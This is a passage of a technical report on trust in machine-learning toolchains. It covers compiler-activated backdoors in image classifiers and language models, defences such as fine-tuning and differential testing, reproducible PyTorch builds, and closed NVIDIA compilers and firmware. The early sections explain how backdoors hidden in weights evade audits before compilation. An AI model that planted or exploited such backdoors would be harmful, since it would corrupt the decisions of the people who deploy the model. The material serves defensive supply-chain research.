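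The figure of 31 probably reflects the limits of the search more than the properties of the models. Any classifier has inputs on which two classes are nearly tied, so a longer search would probably find flips in many of the other 69.

Flips seem to be rare unless someone searches for inputs that cause them. Li and colleagues added random noise to test images and compared ordinary models with versions compiled by `torch.compile` and TensorRT. In 817 of 840 checks, they concluded that the two versions disagreed on at most one in 1,000 noisy copies of an image. Four checks found a higher rate and 19 were inconclusive. Compilation therefore slightly weakens the evidence from earlier accuracy tests, but the effect is negligible for most users of a model that nobody has tampered with.

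### When every binary matches its source

DcL-BD works even if every program involved matches its source exactly. Someone could build TVM from reviewed source with a GCC descended from hex0, and the attack would still succeed because it relies on optimisations that TVM's developers added openly and for good reasons. Diverse double-compiling would correctly pass both GCC and TVM. If the model's compilation were reproducible, two users could confirm that they had the same compiled model, but that model would still contain the backdoor. Recompiling a model with a clean compiler removes ImpNet's backdoor but activates DcL-BD.

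The attacker puts the backdoor in the model's weights, millions of numbers that no person wrote and no reviewer can read like source code. Bootstrapping from a small seed can establish where the compiler came from, but it doesn't cover the weights, which the user got from a stranger.

A second machine-learning compiler would not give the user an equivalent of Wheeler's test, which depends on an exact match. Even for a model with no backdoor, the outputs of two compiled versions differ in their last digits, so a small mismatch is not evidence of a backdoor. Two compiled versions of a backdoored model would normally choose the same classes unless the tester happened to use the trigger.

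Translation validation is less promising against DcL-BD than against ImpNet. Chen and colleagues considered an existing validator for MLIR, but it supports only a limited set of optimisations and mainly detects logical errors, which DcL-BD does not need. Checking each optimisation against a small tolerance would not help much, since each may change the numbers by no more than ordinary rounding does. The remaining option is to compare the whole model before and after compilation, which is much harder.

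A compiler could instead keep every operation and its rounding exactly as in the original, but the model would lose much of the speed that people compile models for. This would also help only on one kind of hardware. Möller and colleagues prepared image classifiers that gave different answers on different NVIDIA GPUs running the same software. Across five GPU configurations and three model designs, their attack succeeded more than 94% of the time for every pair of configurations whose arithmetic differed at all. It is narrower than DcL-BD because it changes the answer for particular images chosen in advance, and it became unreliable with more than four images.

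### Language models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, extended this kind of attack to seven language models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. The models made decisions such as whether a medical treatment was safe or whether a software agent should call a tool. The researchers left the optimising software unmodified, as Chen and colleagues had. Average success depended on the kind of optimisation:

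| Optimisation | What it does | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| TorchInductor | Merges operations and generates new kernels | 85.1% |
| CUDA Graphs | Records a series of GPU operations and replays it | 61.7% |
| 8-bit quantisation | Stores numbers with much less precision | 95.4% |

Models prepared for TorchInductor also worked to some extent in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, where average success was 55.3%. The lower figures are modest because each task had only two possible answers. The backdoor was also less well hidden than DcL-BD. In the main TorchInductor tests, the trigger changed about one answer in ten before optimisation, so a tester who knew the trigger would have noticed. Still, the results show that the problem extends beyond small image classifiers.

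### Removing the backdoor by further training

Chen and colleagues tested fine-tuning as a defence, training the downloaded model a little further on clean data. This reduced the attack's success from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% on three models, where chance was 10%, 10% and 1% respectively. They conclude that fine-tuning alone is not sufficient, and note that it requires labelled data and a lot of GPU time. Fine-tuning also did not reliably prevent the unplanted flips. Afterwards, they could still find patterns that caused such flips for 88 to 126 of every 1,000 images they tried.

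Later papers are more optimistic about fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the later layers, which reduced their attack's success rate to 0.6% on average and no more than 2% on any model. Möller and colleagues found that at most 6% of their backdoors still worked after one training step, and less than 1% after three. These results are closer to DcL-BD's than the papers' conclusions suggest, since fine-tuning removed between 84% and 96% of DcL-BD's advantage over chance. But none of these attackers had tried to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning, and an attacker who expected fine-tuning might do better.

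Less demanding measures worked less well. When Wang and colleagues added noise to the inputs, the attack's average success rate fell only to 47%, and on one model it barely changed. Higher numerical precision left the average at 77%, but the trigger then usually worked in the unoptimised model too, where an audit has a better chance of finding it. Möller and colleagues found that changing the number of inputs processed together stopped some backdoors but left others intact.

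These results are mildly reassuring for a team that trains a downloaded model further, because the training may remove the backdoor. A team that uses a downloaded model unchanged, for instance to filter training data, gets no such benefit. If the team compiles that model, an attacker could in principle control which documents pass the filter.

### Comparing the model with its compiled form

The checks by Li and colleagues are more systematic than trying a few images. Their program draws random variations of an input, runs the original and compiled models on each, and stops when it has enough evidence that the rate of disagreement is above or below a chosen limit. It treats both models as black boxes, so it also works with closed compilers such as TensorRT. A typical check took about 13,000 variations with a limit of one in 1,000, but the average for one model was about two million when the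 limit was one in 10,000.

The method is good at finding unintentional compiler errors. A simulated error that altered the weights of one layer by 20% changed only one of 1,000 ordinary predictions, but the program rejected the compiled model on 16 of 30 images. It also rejected a TensorRT build with a real, documented bug on all 30 images tested, and accepted the repaired build on all 30.

It offers much less protection against an attacker. The guarantee covers only the kind of variation the tester chose, and random noise will practically never produce a trigger, so a model prepared like DcL-BD's could pass. Comparing the two versions on real requests would expose the trigger when someone used it, as long as the original model still ignored it. But running the slower original alongside the compiled model removes the efficiency gained by compiling, and an operator who compared only a sample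 of requests could miss a trigger used once.

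## PyTorch built from source

A full-source bootstrap ends with a C++ compiler of known origin, which someone must then use to compile the machine-learning framework. GNU Guix has included a PyTorch package since August 2021. *Courtès* (jake, 2021), a short item on the news site LWN, quotes Ludovic Courtès, one of the packagers, on two surprises. The first was that PyTorch, which looks like a Python package, is mostly a large C++ program whose Python installation script leaves most of the build to the build tool CMake. The second was that it bundled the source code of 41 other projects, from small helper libraries to large neural-network tools.

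The same compiler compiles the bundled source code and the rest of PyTorch, so bundling does not break the chain to the seed. Guix avoids bundling mainly because separate packages are easier to audit and to update when someone finds a security flaw. But a separate package needs an identifiable version, and some of these projects never made proper releases. In January 2025, Guix's recipe for cpuinfo, a library that detects a processor's features, still included a note that the repository had no tagged versions, so Guix identified the version by its commit.

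The first package was also not reproducible. Courtès (2021) reported in *python-pytorch is not reproducible* that Guix's two build farms had produced different copies of PyTorch's main CPU library. By October, discussion in the same bug report had moved to NNPACK, one of the dependencies. Nothing suggested tampering, but an outsider could not have used one farm's binary to confirm the other's.

### Source files that PyTorch generates

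Generated source files, which live-bootstrap rejects, are a bigger problem than bundled libraries. A copy of Guix's commit history hosted by PantherX, a Guix-based system, shows that in June 2024 Guix moved to PyTorch 2.2.1, began regenerating such files during the build, and replaced the remaining bundled libraries with separate packages.

Three of PyTorch's generator scripts need a compiled PyTorch to run. They write C++ code for TorchScript, an older compiler inside PyTorch. Das (2025), in *gnu*, a later update of the package, includes the workaround:

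```
1. Write placeholder files with empty tables
2. Compile PyTorch with the placeholders
3. Run the three scripts with this PyTorch to write the real files
4. Compile again with the real files
```

PyTorch's developers keep the generated files in their source repository, so an ordinary build skips these steps. PyTorch resembles a self-hosting compiler in one small way, since an earlier version generated part of the next version's source. A tampered copy could pass on a backdoor this way, but only as C++ text that a reviewer can read, whereas Thompson's backdoor left no trace in the source.

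Guix also stops PyTorch's build script from fetching NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and leaves out Kineto, a profiling library. It maintains special versions of some libraries, including QNNPACK and miniz, for PyTorch. A security fix to the ordinary version of one of these libraries does not automatically reach PyTorch, so unbundling them brings less benefit.

### Keeping up with new versions

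The 2024 update was part of a series of 32 patches. Elsing (2024, *gnu*) posted the third version of the series on 20 March, and Guix accepted the PyTorch update three months later. *Update PyTorch to 2.5.1* (Elsing, 2025) lists the 11 more patches it took to go from PyTorch 2.4.0 to 2.5.1, most of them for other libraries. The patch that makes PyTorch 2.7.0 use Guix's own libraries is 442 lines long and edits PyTorch's build files, which any new release may change.

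A minor dependency can add another language's compiler to a build. PyTorch's tests use a small library, expecttest, which in 2024 needed the packaging tool Poetry. In *PyTorch with ROCm*, Elsing (2024) traced Poetry's dependencies through two more packages to one that needs a Rust compiler. Guix therefore had to bootstrap rustc before it could build PyTorch, even though it skips PyTorch's tests because they take too long. In Nixpkgs, where Jansen still needed a prebuilt rustc binary, a dependency like this would add that binary to the tools used to build PyTorch.

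Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose users normally compile their own software, also disables the tests in its PyTorch recipe. Both projects change how PyTorch is built and then ship it without running its developers' tests. A packaging mistake that slightly changed the arithmetic could go unnoticed for a while.

Guix usually packages new PyTorch versions somewhat late. Das submitted version 2.7.0 about six weeks after its release, and Guix had accepted it by late June 2025. ecosyste.ms' *python-pytorch* listed 2.10.0 as Guix's latest version in March 2026. Gentoo is faster. Its *pytorch* page shows that it added versions 2.9.0 and 2.9.1 within two weeks of their release in late 2025. By August 2026 it had a recipe for 2.13.0, the newest version until September (Gentoo, 2026).

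In early 2026 Debian still had PyTorch 2.6.0, four feature releases behind 2.10.0, when its bug tracker received a report of a security flaw that 2.10.0 had fixed. An attacker could craft a file of model weights that corrupted memory when loaded, even in the loading mode meant to be safe for untrusted files, and might then run code on the machine. Debian had caught up by May, according to its *Accepted pytorch 2.12.0+dfsg2-2 (source) into unstable* (2026). Someone who chooses a slower package to avoid a hypothetical compiler backdoor may get a known security hole instead, unless the packagers add the fix to the old version.

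The effect on speed is less clear. Santos (2023), in *Python-pytorch slow*, found that a beginner's tutorial ran noticeably slower with Guix's PyTorch than with the version from Conda, another package manager, when both used only the CPU. Santos gave no timings and closed the report in February 2025 because it no longer applied. Guix's main package does leave out two libraries of fast CPU routines, FBGEMM and NNPACK, which require processor instructions that older machines lack. Elsing's patches included a variant of the package with both.

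### Four distributions compared

Guix, Nixpkgs, Debian and Gentoo all compile PyTorch from source, but their compilers have different origins. Guix builds its compiler up from hex0, with the help of a prebuilt Guile binary. Nixpkgs has used a readable seed on x86 since January 2026. Debian's compilers descend from earlier Debian binaries, and a Gentoo installation normally begins with a prebuilt base system. Debian and Gentoo users can see which source went into PyTorch, but a self-copying backdoor in an old compiler could still have reached their builds.

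Nixpkgs users also need to check which PyTorch package they install, because only `torch` has any connection to the seed. It compiles PyTorch from source, while `torch-bin` repackages the binaries that PyTorch's developers publish.

The distributions also differ in GPU support, which matters more to most people who train models. According to Guix's *python-pytorch* page, the package still had no GPU support in April 2025. Elsing maintains a version for AMD GPUs in separate channels, which are package collections that users can add to Guix. This version relies on ROCm, AMD's largely open-source GPU platform.

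Compiling the ROCm libraries takes a lot of memory. Elsing started building one of them, Composable Kernel, for its default set of GPU types, but cancelled the build after it had used more than 32 GB and then built it for a single type. Another component contained a modified copy of LLVM. Elsing could not readily tell how it differed from the original or from AMD's main version, so a reviewer would have to compare all three.

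Gentoo's package supports both NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, but NVIDIA support requires the closed-source CUDA toolkit. The 2.13.0 recipe also turns off NCCL and two faster ways of computing attention, a central operation in most language models. Without NCCL, the package is poorly suited to training on many NVIDIA GPUs at once.

### Precompiled kernels in a source build

Gentoo's AMD option for PyTorch can add precompiled GPU kernels to a build that is otherwise from source. The kernels come from AOTriton, a library whose developers write them in Triton and compile them in advance. PyTorch uses AOTriton for memory-efficient attention on AMD GPUs, and Gentoo users can switch this feature on or off.

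The PyTorch recipe no longer downloads these kernels itself. A June 2026 recipe from Gentoo still lists an AOTriton binary archive, apparently left over from an older version, but does not fetch it. Like the 2.13.0 recipe, it looks for a copy of AOTriton already on the machine. Gentoo provides one in a separate package. Gentoo's *aotriton-bin* page labels it a "binary package", and the listing *sci-libs/aotriton-bin* shows it in Gentoo's main collection in June 2026. The recipe for this package downloads compiled libraries and kernels from AOTriton's release page.

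A Gentoo user can compile all of PyTorch from source and still train with AOTriton attention kernels that somebody else compiled. If a tampered Triton or LLVM had produced those kernels, rebuilding PyTorch would not remove the tampering. AOTriton's source is public, so Gentoo could compile the kernels too, but it would first need to build Triton and a suitable LLVM.

Closed-source binaries can also enter a CPU-only build. Arch Linux's *python-pytorch* (2026) package depends on MKL, Intel's closed-source mathematics library, for functions including matrix multiplication. Gentoo users can choose between MKL and OpenBLAS, an open-source alternative. For someone who wants to build everything from a bootstrap seed, that choice matters more than most of the 41 bundled libraries, because those come as source code.

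### Rebuilding packages from PyPI

Most people get PyTorch and related packages from PyPI, not from a distribution. Two 2026 studies tested whether outsiders could rebuild PyPI packages and get the same files.

*No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) began with 12,180 popular releases and removed 1,731 that contained compiled code, because neither of the rebuilding tools it used, Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild, can handle them. This left 10,449 releases written entirely in Python. The tools look for the source of each release, rebuild it and produce a wheel, Python's format for ready-to-install packages.

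| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Wheel identical to PyPI's, byte for byte | 1,092 (15.4% of wheels) | 1,131 (19.1% of wheels) |
| Source confirmed to match PyPI's | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Equivalent to PyPI's wheel, among those with matching source | 3,588 (60.2%) | 4,374 (78.9%) |

Each tool exactly reproduced only about one in nine or ten of the releases it started with. Many attempts failed before producing anything to compare. Macaron's most common problem was finding the right repository or commit, which accounted for 42% of its failures. A build could also succeed but produce the wrong version. For the package freezegun, Macaron followed a signed record to a commit just before the developers changed the version number, and built version 1.5.1 instead of 1.5.2.

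Most of the differences between wheels were harmless. Each wheel records which build tool made it, so a newer version of the tool changes the wheel. The wheel also lists a hash of every file it contains, so a change to one file also changes the list. To count equivalent wheels, Dietrich and White wrote a program that ignores such differences, as well as comments and line endings. They checked its rules by hand but did not prove them safe. The last row of the table is therefore weaker evidence than a matching hash, but much more useful than a check that flags more than 80% of rebuilds.

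*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) studied 34,005 packages from four collections, including 9,000 from PyPI. Half of the PyPI packages had attestations, which are signed records of the source and the automated process behind a release. The researchers' program rebuilt 49.1% of the PyPI packages without attestations. Of these rebuilds, 64.6% matched the published package, either exactly or apart from differences that should not affect how it runs. This means about 32% of the PyPI packages without attestations were successfully reproduced. The true rate for PyPI is probably lower, because the researchers excluded packages with no linked public repository.

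Packages with attestations matched much more often when rebuilt, mostly because their developers followed better build practices. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same PyPI packages with and without using the attestations, using them raised the share that matched by only 3.6 percentage points.

They also investigated 134 mismatched packages from the four collections and identified 185 causes:

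- Different versions of build tools or dependencies accounted for 47.
- In 38 cases, an automated release process had changed the source before building it.
- Another 28 involved files that the release process had generated and the rebuild had not.
- Unfixed timestamps accounted for 18.

For example, the original build of a package called tidesurf used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python-like code into C. The rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different C files. Nobody had recorded the original version.

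Debian achieves its much higher rate partly because it builds packages on its own machines and records the build environment. Nix fixes the whole environment in each package's recipe. Malka and Engelen's monitoring system uses this to collect signed hashes from independent builders, and received more than 150,000 reports in an experimental deployment. The low rates on PyPI thus reflect missing records more than Python itself.

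### Packages with compiled code

Solarin and colleagues found that wheels with compiled parts matched "far less often" than pure Python ones, because the result depends on the compiler, its settings and the platform. Only 5 of the 185 causes they identified were differences in compiled files, but that analysis covered only packages with attestations, whose developers tend to have better build practices. Dietrich and White excluded packages with compiled code, so their results can't show whether those packages match less often.

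The gap matters because a compiler backdoor could hide in compiled packages such as PyTorch, Triton and NumPy. The studies had most success with pure Python wheels, which least need a rebuild because users can check them without one.

Neither study reports a result for PyTorch. Its published binaries would be an unusually hard case because they contain libraries from several other projects and GPU code built with NVIDIA's compiler.

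### A CPU stack that starts from a small seed

On an x86 machine without a GPU, someone can already run PyTorch on software that Guix traces back to hex0. This covers GCC, the C library, the Python interpreter, PyTorch's core and the C++ libraries it uses. It could also cover the C++ that `torch.compile` generates for the CPU, as long as Guix's own compiler compiles it. The Guile binary, the running kernel and the firmware are exceptions, as they are for the Guix chain itself.

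The chain ends when the user installs a compiled package from PyPI, which people who train models do routinely. Anyone who wants to keep the chain intact must find each such package in Guix or write a recipe for it. The bootstrap chain for ARM is also unfinished. In 2024 a bug in cpuinfo made its tests fail on 64-bit ARM, and Elsing could build the updated PyTorch package only for 64-bit x86.

Three people, Courtès, Elsing and Das, wrote nearly all the Guix updates described here. A large AI developer could easily pay several full-time packagers, run PyTorch's tests and add the faster CPU libraries. That would shorten the delay and probably recover most of the lost speed.

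No AI developer is publicly known to train models on a PyTorch built from a small seed. A CPU-only package is of little use for training large models, which runs on GPUs, but a developer could use one today to clean training data or test small models. For a full training run, the same C++ compiler could build PyTorch's core, but the GPU kernels would need their own bootstrap chain.

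## NVIDIA's closed GPU compiler and the hardware beneath it

Open-source tools can do most of the work of compiling a GPU kernel for an NVIDIA card, but NVIDIA's closed-source ptxas does the final translation to machine code. Even if someone built PyTorch, Triton and LLVM with a C++ compiler bootstrapped from hex0, a readable seed, the kernels would still pass through ptxas, which nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild. AMD publishes the source of its GPU compiler, so a chain from that seed can extend to the machine code of an AMD card, although both companies' cards also run closed firmware.

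### The last step to machine code

When nvcc compiles GPU code written in C++, it runs two NVIDIA programs in turn. The first, cicc, converts the code to a variant of LLVM's intermediate language and then to PTX. The second, ptxas, converts the PTX to SASS. Clang and LLVM can replace cicc, since together they also compile this kind of C++ to PTX, but there is no open substitute for ptxas on the GPUs that most large training runs use.

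| Step | What does it | Can outsiders build it from source? |
|---|---|---|
| C++ GPU code to PTX | cicc | No, but Clang and LLVM can do the same job |
| Triton kernel to PTX | Triton and LLVM | Yes |
| PTX to SASS, in advance | ptxas | No |
| PTX to SASS, when the program runs | The PTX compiler in NVIDIA's driver | No |
| Tile IR (a newer alternative to PTX) to SASS | tileiras, or the driver | No |

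Triton therefore avoids cicc but not ptxas. Yan, Wang and Chu (2022), in *POSTER*, show that TVM and XLA do the same. Building Triton from source does not avoid ptxas either, because the build script normally downloads a prebuilt copy and puts it in the package.

Writing SASS directly is harder than writing PTX, partly because SASS is largely undocumented and changes between GPU generations. On recent GPUs, each 16-byte instruction also includes scheduling information, such as how long to wait for an earlier result. If the compiler gets this wrong, the GPU may read a result before it is ready. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Ptxas slow*, one contributor advised against writing a replacement for ptxas. It would be difficult without NVIDIA's confidential hardware documentation, and much of the work would have to be redone for each new architecture.

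Even companies that write their own compilers depend on NVIDIA's. Modular, which makes the programming language Mojo, builds NVIDIA's PTX compiler library into its products. CUDA 13 dropped GPUs from before 2018, so when Modular moved to it, the company had to add a way for owners of older cards to supply their own copy of ptxas, according to Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX*.

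In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced CUDA Tile IR, an alternative to PTX that describes operations on blocks of data instead of individual threads. The company opened the language's definition and some of its tools on 19 December, according to grypp, an NVIDIA compiler engineer. NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes an early version of Triton that can use Tile IR in place of PTX, at first only on Blackwell, the company's newest GPU generation at the time. But either the closed driver or a closed program called tileiras still produces the machine code, according to the instructions in NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR*.

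### What outsiders know about ptxas

The GitHub user GrigoryEvko reverse-engineered the version of ptxas in CUDA 13.0 and published a detailed but unofficial description of it, *PTXAS v13.0*. *PTXAS v13.0* gives the binary's size as 37.7 MB, more than 100,000 times that of hex0. NVIDIA removed the function names from the binary. The program has about 40,000 functions and 159 optimisation phases, and GrigoryEvko found no LLVM code or other outside optimiser in it.

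ptxas is harder to study than cicc because it contains no LLVM code. grigoryevko's *CICC v13.0* reports that cicc is larger, at 60 MB, but that NVIDIA based it on LLVM 20, so an analyst can compare much of it with public source. ptxas has no comparable public source, and grigoryevko's *Methodology* reports names for only 319 of its functions, or 0.8%. A decompiler turned 99% of the functions into approximate C code, but a reader still has to work out what each one is for.

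The analysis software also identified GCC as the compiler that built ptxas. Although ptxas cannot pass a backdoor to its own next version, if the GCC on NVIDIA's build machines had a self-copying backdoor, it could add a backdoor to every ptxas release. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out because they don't know where NVIDIA's copy of GCC came from.

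Anyone who wanted to check or replace ptxas would also have to deal with its relatives:

- NVIDIA's program for joining compiled GPU files, nvlink, contains a second copy. grigoryevko, in *Embedded ptxas*, estimates that this copy makes up about 95% of nvlink's machine code.
- The driver has its own PTX compiler, which takes up about 28 MB in the version that Debian's *libnvidia-ptxjitcompiler1* packages.
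- NVIDIA also offers a PTX compiler as a library, for products like Modular's.

The copy in nvlink includes a few functions that grigoryevko interprets as deliberately inserting bugs for testing. These functions are probably harmless, but someone auditing the binary for a backdoor would have to tell them from an attacker's code without comments or function names.

### Other closed parts, and what NVIDIA has opened

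Like cuBLAS, NVIDIA's cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations such as convolution, is closed and precompiled. Such binaries sometimes omit PTX to save space and protect trade secrets, in which case users cannot recompile them with a different PTX compiler. The libraries can be replaced. According to the *SCALE Technical Presentation* (2026), the developers of SCALE, a compiler that translates CUDA programs for other companies' GPUs, either rewrite such libraries or substitute the other vendor's. A PyTorch user can also have TorchInductor choose only among kernels from Triton and CUTLASS, whose source is public. ptxas still compiles those kernels, but people can read their code at each stage up to and including the PTX.

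With each driver release, NVIDIA publishes the source code for an open version of the modules that run inside the Linux kernel. Its Blackwell and later GPUs work only with this version. The installer includes prebuilt binaries of these modules, but users can compile their own. NVIDIA says the rest of the driver, including the PTX compiler, is the same whichever version of the modules a user chooses.

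Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small management processor, the GSP, which starts up and manages the GPU. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* states that the GSP takes over tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU. The GSP's firmware is closed, so opening the kernel modules made less of the driver readable than it might seem. Arch Linux's *linux-firmware-nvidia 20261124-1* (2026), a package of firmware for NVIDIA chips, takes up 104 MB, nearly three times as much as ptxas.

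### Why neither test works without source

A bootstrap cannot produce ptxas because there is no source available for the trusted compiler to compile. Diverse double-compiling also fails because both of its compilations start from source. Comparing the output of ptxas with that of an independent PTX compiler would not help either, because the two programs optimise differently and their output would differ even if neither contained a backdoor.

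NVIDIA has the source, so it could run either test itself. Customers would have to trust NVIDIA's report of the result unless an outside auditor repeated the test under a confidentiality agreement. The largest AI developers buy enough GPUs to ask for such an audit, but none is publicly known.

### What outsiders can still check

The easiest check is to compare hashes of the same ptxas release from several download sites and machines, which would reveal a copy altered after NVIDIA published it. An operator can also compile each kernel once, record the hash of the machine code and use the same compiled file on every machine with the same kind of GPU. NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* supports this approach, whereas users cannot control how the driver stores compiled code. Neither measure would reveal a backdoor already in NVIDIA's release.

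Comparing successive releases is less informative. NVIDIA adds support for new GPUs and changes the optimiser, so thousands of functions may differ for legitimate reasons. The addresses in grigoryevko's map of version 13.0 are also wrong for any other version.

The machine code that ptxas writes is easier to study than ptxas itself. Triton keeps the PTX and machine code of each kernel, and PyTorch's documentation explains how to save them. NVIDIA's *CUDA Binary Utilities* describes two NVIDIA disassemblers that turn the machine code into readable SASS. Both are closed programs from the company that makes ptxas, so a cautious analyst would also want an independent disassembler.

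In *NVLift* (February 2026), Wan, Tan and Tian went a step further and translated SASS back into LLVM's intermediate language, for which many analysis tools exist. NVIDIA's documentation gives little more than each instruction's name and purpose, so they worked out the details by experiment. They paused a program on the GPU just before an instruction, put chosen values into its inputs, ran that one instruction and looked at the result. They covered 47 instructions of the 2018 Turing generation, which make up 88% of the instructions in popular NVIDIA libraries. However, they translated only 11 kernels and confirmed that 5 of the translations behaved correctly. A long kernel is likely to contain at least one instruction they didn't cover, so this method is still far from able to check cuBLAS.

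Proving that ptxas had translated a kernel correctly would require exact definitions of its input language, PTX, and its output language, SASS. Valpey, Carleton and colleagues (2024) are working on formal specifications of both in *The ROCetta Project*. With those, a validator could check the translation of each kernel, and nobody would need to trust ptxas.

Operators can also test results by running a multiplication with cuBLAS, repeating it elsewhere and comparing the answers. A Triton kernel on the same GPU makes a poor comparison because ptxas compiled it too, whereas a CPU or an AMD GPU avoids NVIDIA's compiler altogether. Floating-point answers will differ slightly, but whole-number multiplication gives the same result in any order if the totals don't overflow. Such tests would catch a fault that affects many inputs but would almost certainly miss one like ImpNet's, which affects only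 inputs with a trigger.

### Open compilers for NVIDIA GPUs

In 2022 Yan and colleagues showed that ptxas can be replaced. Their compiler, GASS, adds about 14,000 lines to LLVM and writes SASS directly. They used Triton to generate matrix multiplications for a V100, a training GPU from 2017, and compiled them with both GASS and ptxas. The GASS versions were on average 3% faster. GASS still needed NVIDIA's closed driver to load the kernels. It covered the then-recent Volta, Turing and Ampere generations, and is now mainly of historical interest because most large training runs use later GPUs.

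The most active open alternative is NVK, part of the Mesa graphics project. It replaces both NVIDIA's compiler and the part of the driver that runs outside the kernel. Its compiler is written in Rust, so a bootstrapped build also needs a bootstrapped rustc. According to Mesa's *nvk.rst*, NVK supports GPUs from Kepler (2012) to Ada, as well as consumer Blackwell cards.

That list leaves out the GPUs that matter most for training. Ekstrand (2025) wrote in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* that NVK should in theory mostly work on Hopper, the H100's generation, but that its developers could not test this because most of them had no Hopper card. An AI developer could remove that obstacle by lending them a few cards.

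NVK, an open-source alternative to NVIDIA's driver, has come close to matching its speed at matrix multiplication. In a small benchmark reported by Herbst (2025) in *Cooperative Matrix in NVK*, NVK began at 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's driver and rose to 70% in the main version and 92% in a development version. A few corrections made most of the difference, including one that doubled the speed by letting the GPU work on more groups of threads at once. However, a small benchmark is weak evidence of how fast a whole training run would be, and NVK implements the graphics standard Vulkan, whereas PyTorch's NVIDIA support relies on CUDA.

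NVK also does not remove NVIDIA's firmware. Its Blackwell support relies on a firmware release from NVIDIA (airlied, 2025, *nvk*). NVIDIA signs its GPU firmware, which stops an attacker from loading an altered version but also stops anyone from loading an open one. An open driver can still run closed GPU code. For example, NVK provides NVIDIA's image-upscaling feature by loading the company's precompiled binaries (Tom's Hardware, *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support*).

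A large AI developer could probably now have AI models write a successor to GASS for the one or two types of GPU it uses. GASS is much smaller than the C compiler that Claude wrote, although it relies on LLVM for much of the compilation. The developer could test each kernel against the version that ptxas produces. The main risk is scheduling mistakes that corrupt a number only occasionally, which tests may miss.

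### AMD's open compiler

AMD's ROCm compiler, based on Clang and LLVM, generates GPU machine code directly, with no closed step like ptxas. AMD also publishes manuals for its GPUs' instruction sets. A full-source bootstrap that reaches a modern C++ compiler can therefore continue through AMD's compiler to the kernels. ROCm's counterpart to cuBLAS, rocBLAS, is also open source, and Elsing compiled it along with the rest of ROCm for Guix.

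Using an open compiler on AMD hardware doesn't sacrifice speed, because AMD's other customers use the same one. How AMD and NVIDIA GPUs compare for training depends on the model and on how well people have tuned its kernels. Elsing gave no timings and tested ROCm on only one GPU, a consumer card, where it "seemed to work fine".

Zaneham's *Booth* describes a small, independent hobby compiler that turns CUDA C and Triton kernels into machine code for AMD's RDNA 2, 3 and 4 consumer GPUs. It does not use LLVM, and building it requires only a C compiler, so it could come much earlier in a bootstrap chain than ROCm. A tester could also compile the same kernel with Booth and ROCm, run both versions and compare the results. For NVIDIA cards, Booth produces only PTX.

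| Compiler | GPUs it covers | Speed | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASS (2022) | NVIDIA Volta, Turing and Ampere | 1.03 times that of ptxas, for matrix multiplication on a V100 | NVIDIA's driver libraries and firmware |
| NVK | NVIDIA Kepler to Ada and consumer Blackwell; Hopper untested in 2025 | 70% to 92% of NVIDIA's driver on one small benchmark | NVIDIA's firmware |
| ROCm | AMD's data-centre GPUs and some consumer cards | AMD's own standard compiler | AMD's firmware |

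AMD's firmware is closed too. When Linux 6.7 was new, Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported that the firmware for more than a decade of AMD GPUs totaled 80 MB. The GSP firmware for just three generations of NVIDIA cards totaled 62 MB. Both are too large for people to review as machine code.

Outsiders are in much the same position with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as with NVIDIA's GPUs. XLA is open source, but the part that generates TPU machine code comes in a closed library, libtpu. Amazon's Neuron compiler for Trainium, which accepts programs in XLA's open format, is also largely closed, although Amazon has announced plans to open parts of it. Google and Amazon can bootstrap their compilers because they have the source, but their customers can't.

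### Processors, microcode and firmware

A readable seed provides no evidence about the processor that runs it. Hex0's 181 or 357 bytes do what their author intended only if the processor carries out each instruction correctly. Thompson pointed out that a backdoor could be in the microcode, a layer of instructions inside the processor that controls how it executes some program instructions. Manufacturers correct microcode with closed updates, which the computer loads each time it starts. Servers also contain closed firmware in their management controllers, network cards and disks.

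In 2025 Google researchers showed that someone with administrator access could load altered microcode into several generations of AMD processors, because of a flaw in how the processors checked signatures. They demonstrated this by making the instruction that should return a random number always return 4. AMD has issued a fix. Making a processor recognise a compiler and insert a backdoor into the compiler's output would be far harder, and nobody is publicly known to have done it.

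Building on varied hardware and comparing hashes, as suggested for the bootstrap chain, reduces the risk from processors as well as firmware. An older computer helps because its chip predates the compiler, but a later microcode or firmware update could still target that compiler. The flaw Google found affected several generations of processors, so old and new machines from the same manufacturer are not fully independent.

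The method works well for compilers but is much weaker for GPUs. GPUs from different makers round their results differently, so a small mismatch is not evidence of tampering. Repeating a large training run on a second maker's hardware would also roughly double its cost. A developer could more easily afford to repeat a random sample of the calculations.

Chips from different designers may also share a manufacturer. TSMC makes the main training chips of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, so comparing any two of these chips might not reveal tampering at the factory.

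## Past attacks on build systems and what rebuilding would have caught

In the well-documented attacks on software builds, the attackers tampered with developers' tools, build servers, release archives and published packages. None of them tampered with a processor, and none is known to have used a self-copying compiler backdoor. In most cases, someone who rebuilt the software from its public source on a clean machine, even with an ordinary compiler, would have seen that the result differed from the released version.

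### Seven incidents

In 2009 a virus called Induc spread among programmers who used Delphi, a development environment for Windows. It replaced a compiled library that Delphi puts into every program, so each new program carried the virus and could infect another programmer's copy of Delphi. According to Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009), the company's analysts found it in mid-August; by then it had spread unnoticed for several months because it did no damage. eWeek's *Security researchers find virus targeting Delphi programs* reports that the security company Sophos had more than 3,000 different infected programs by 19 August.

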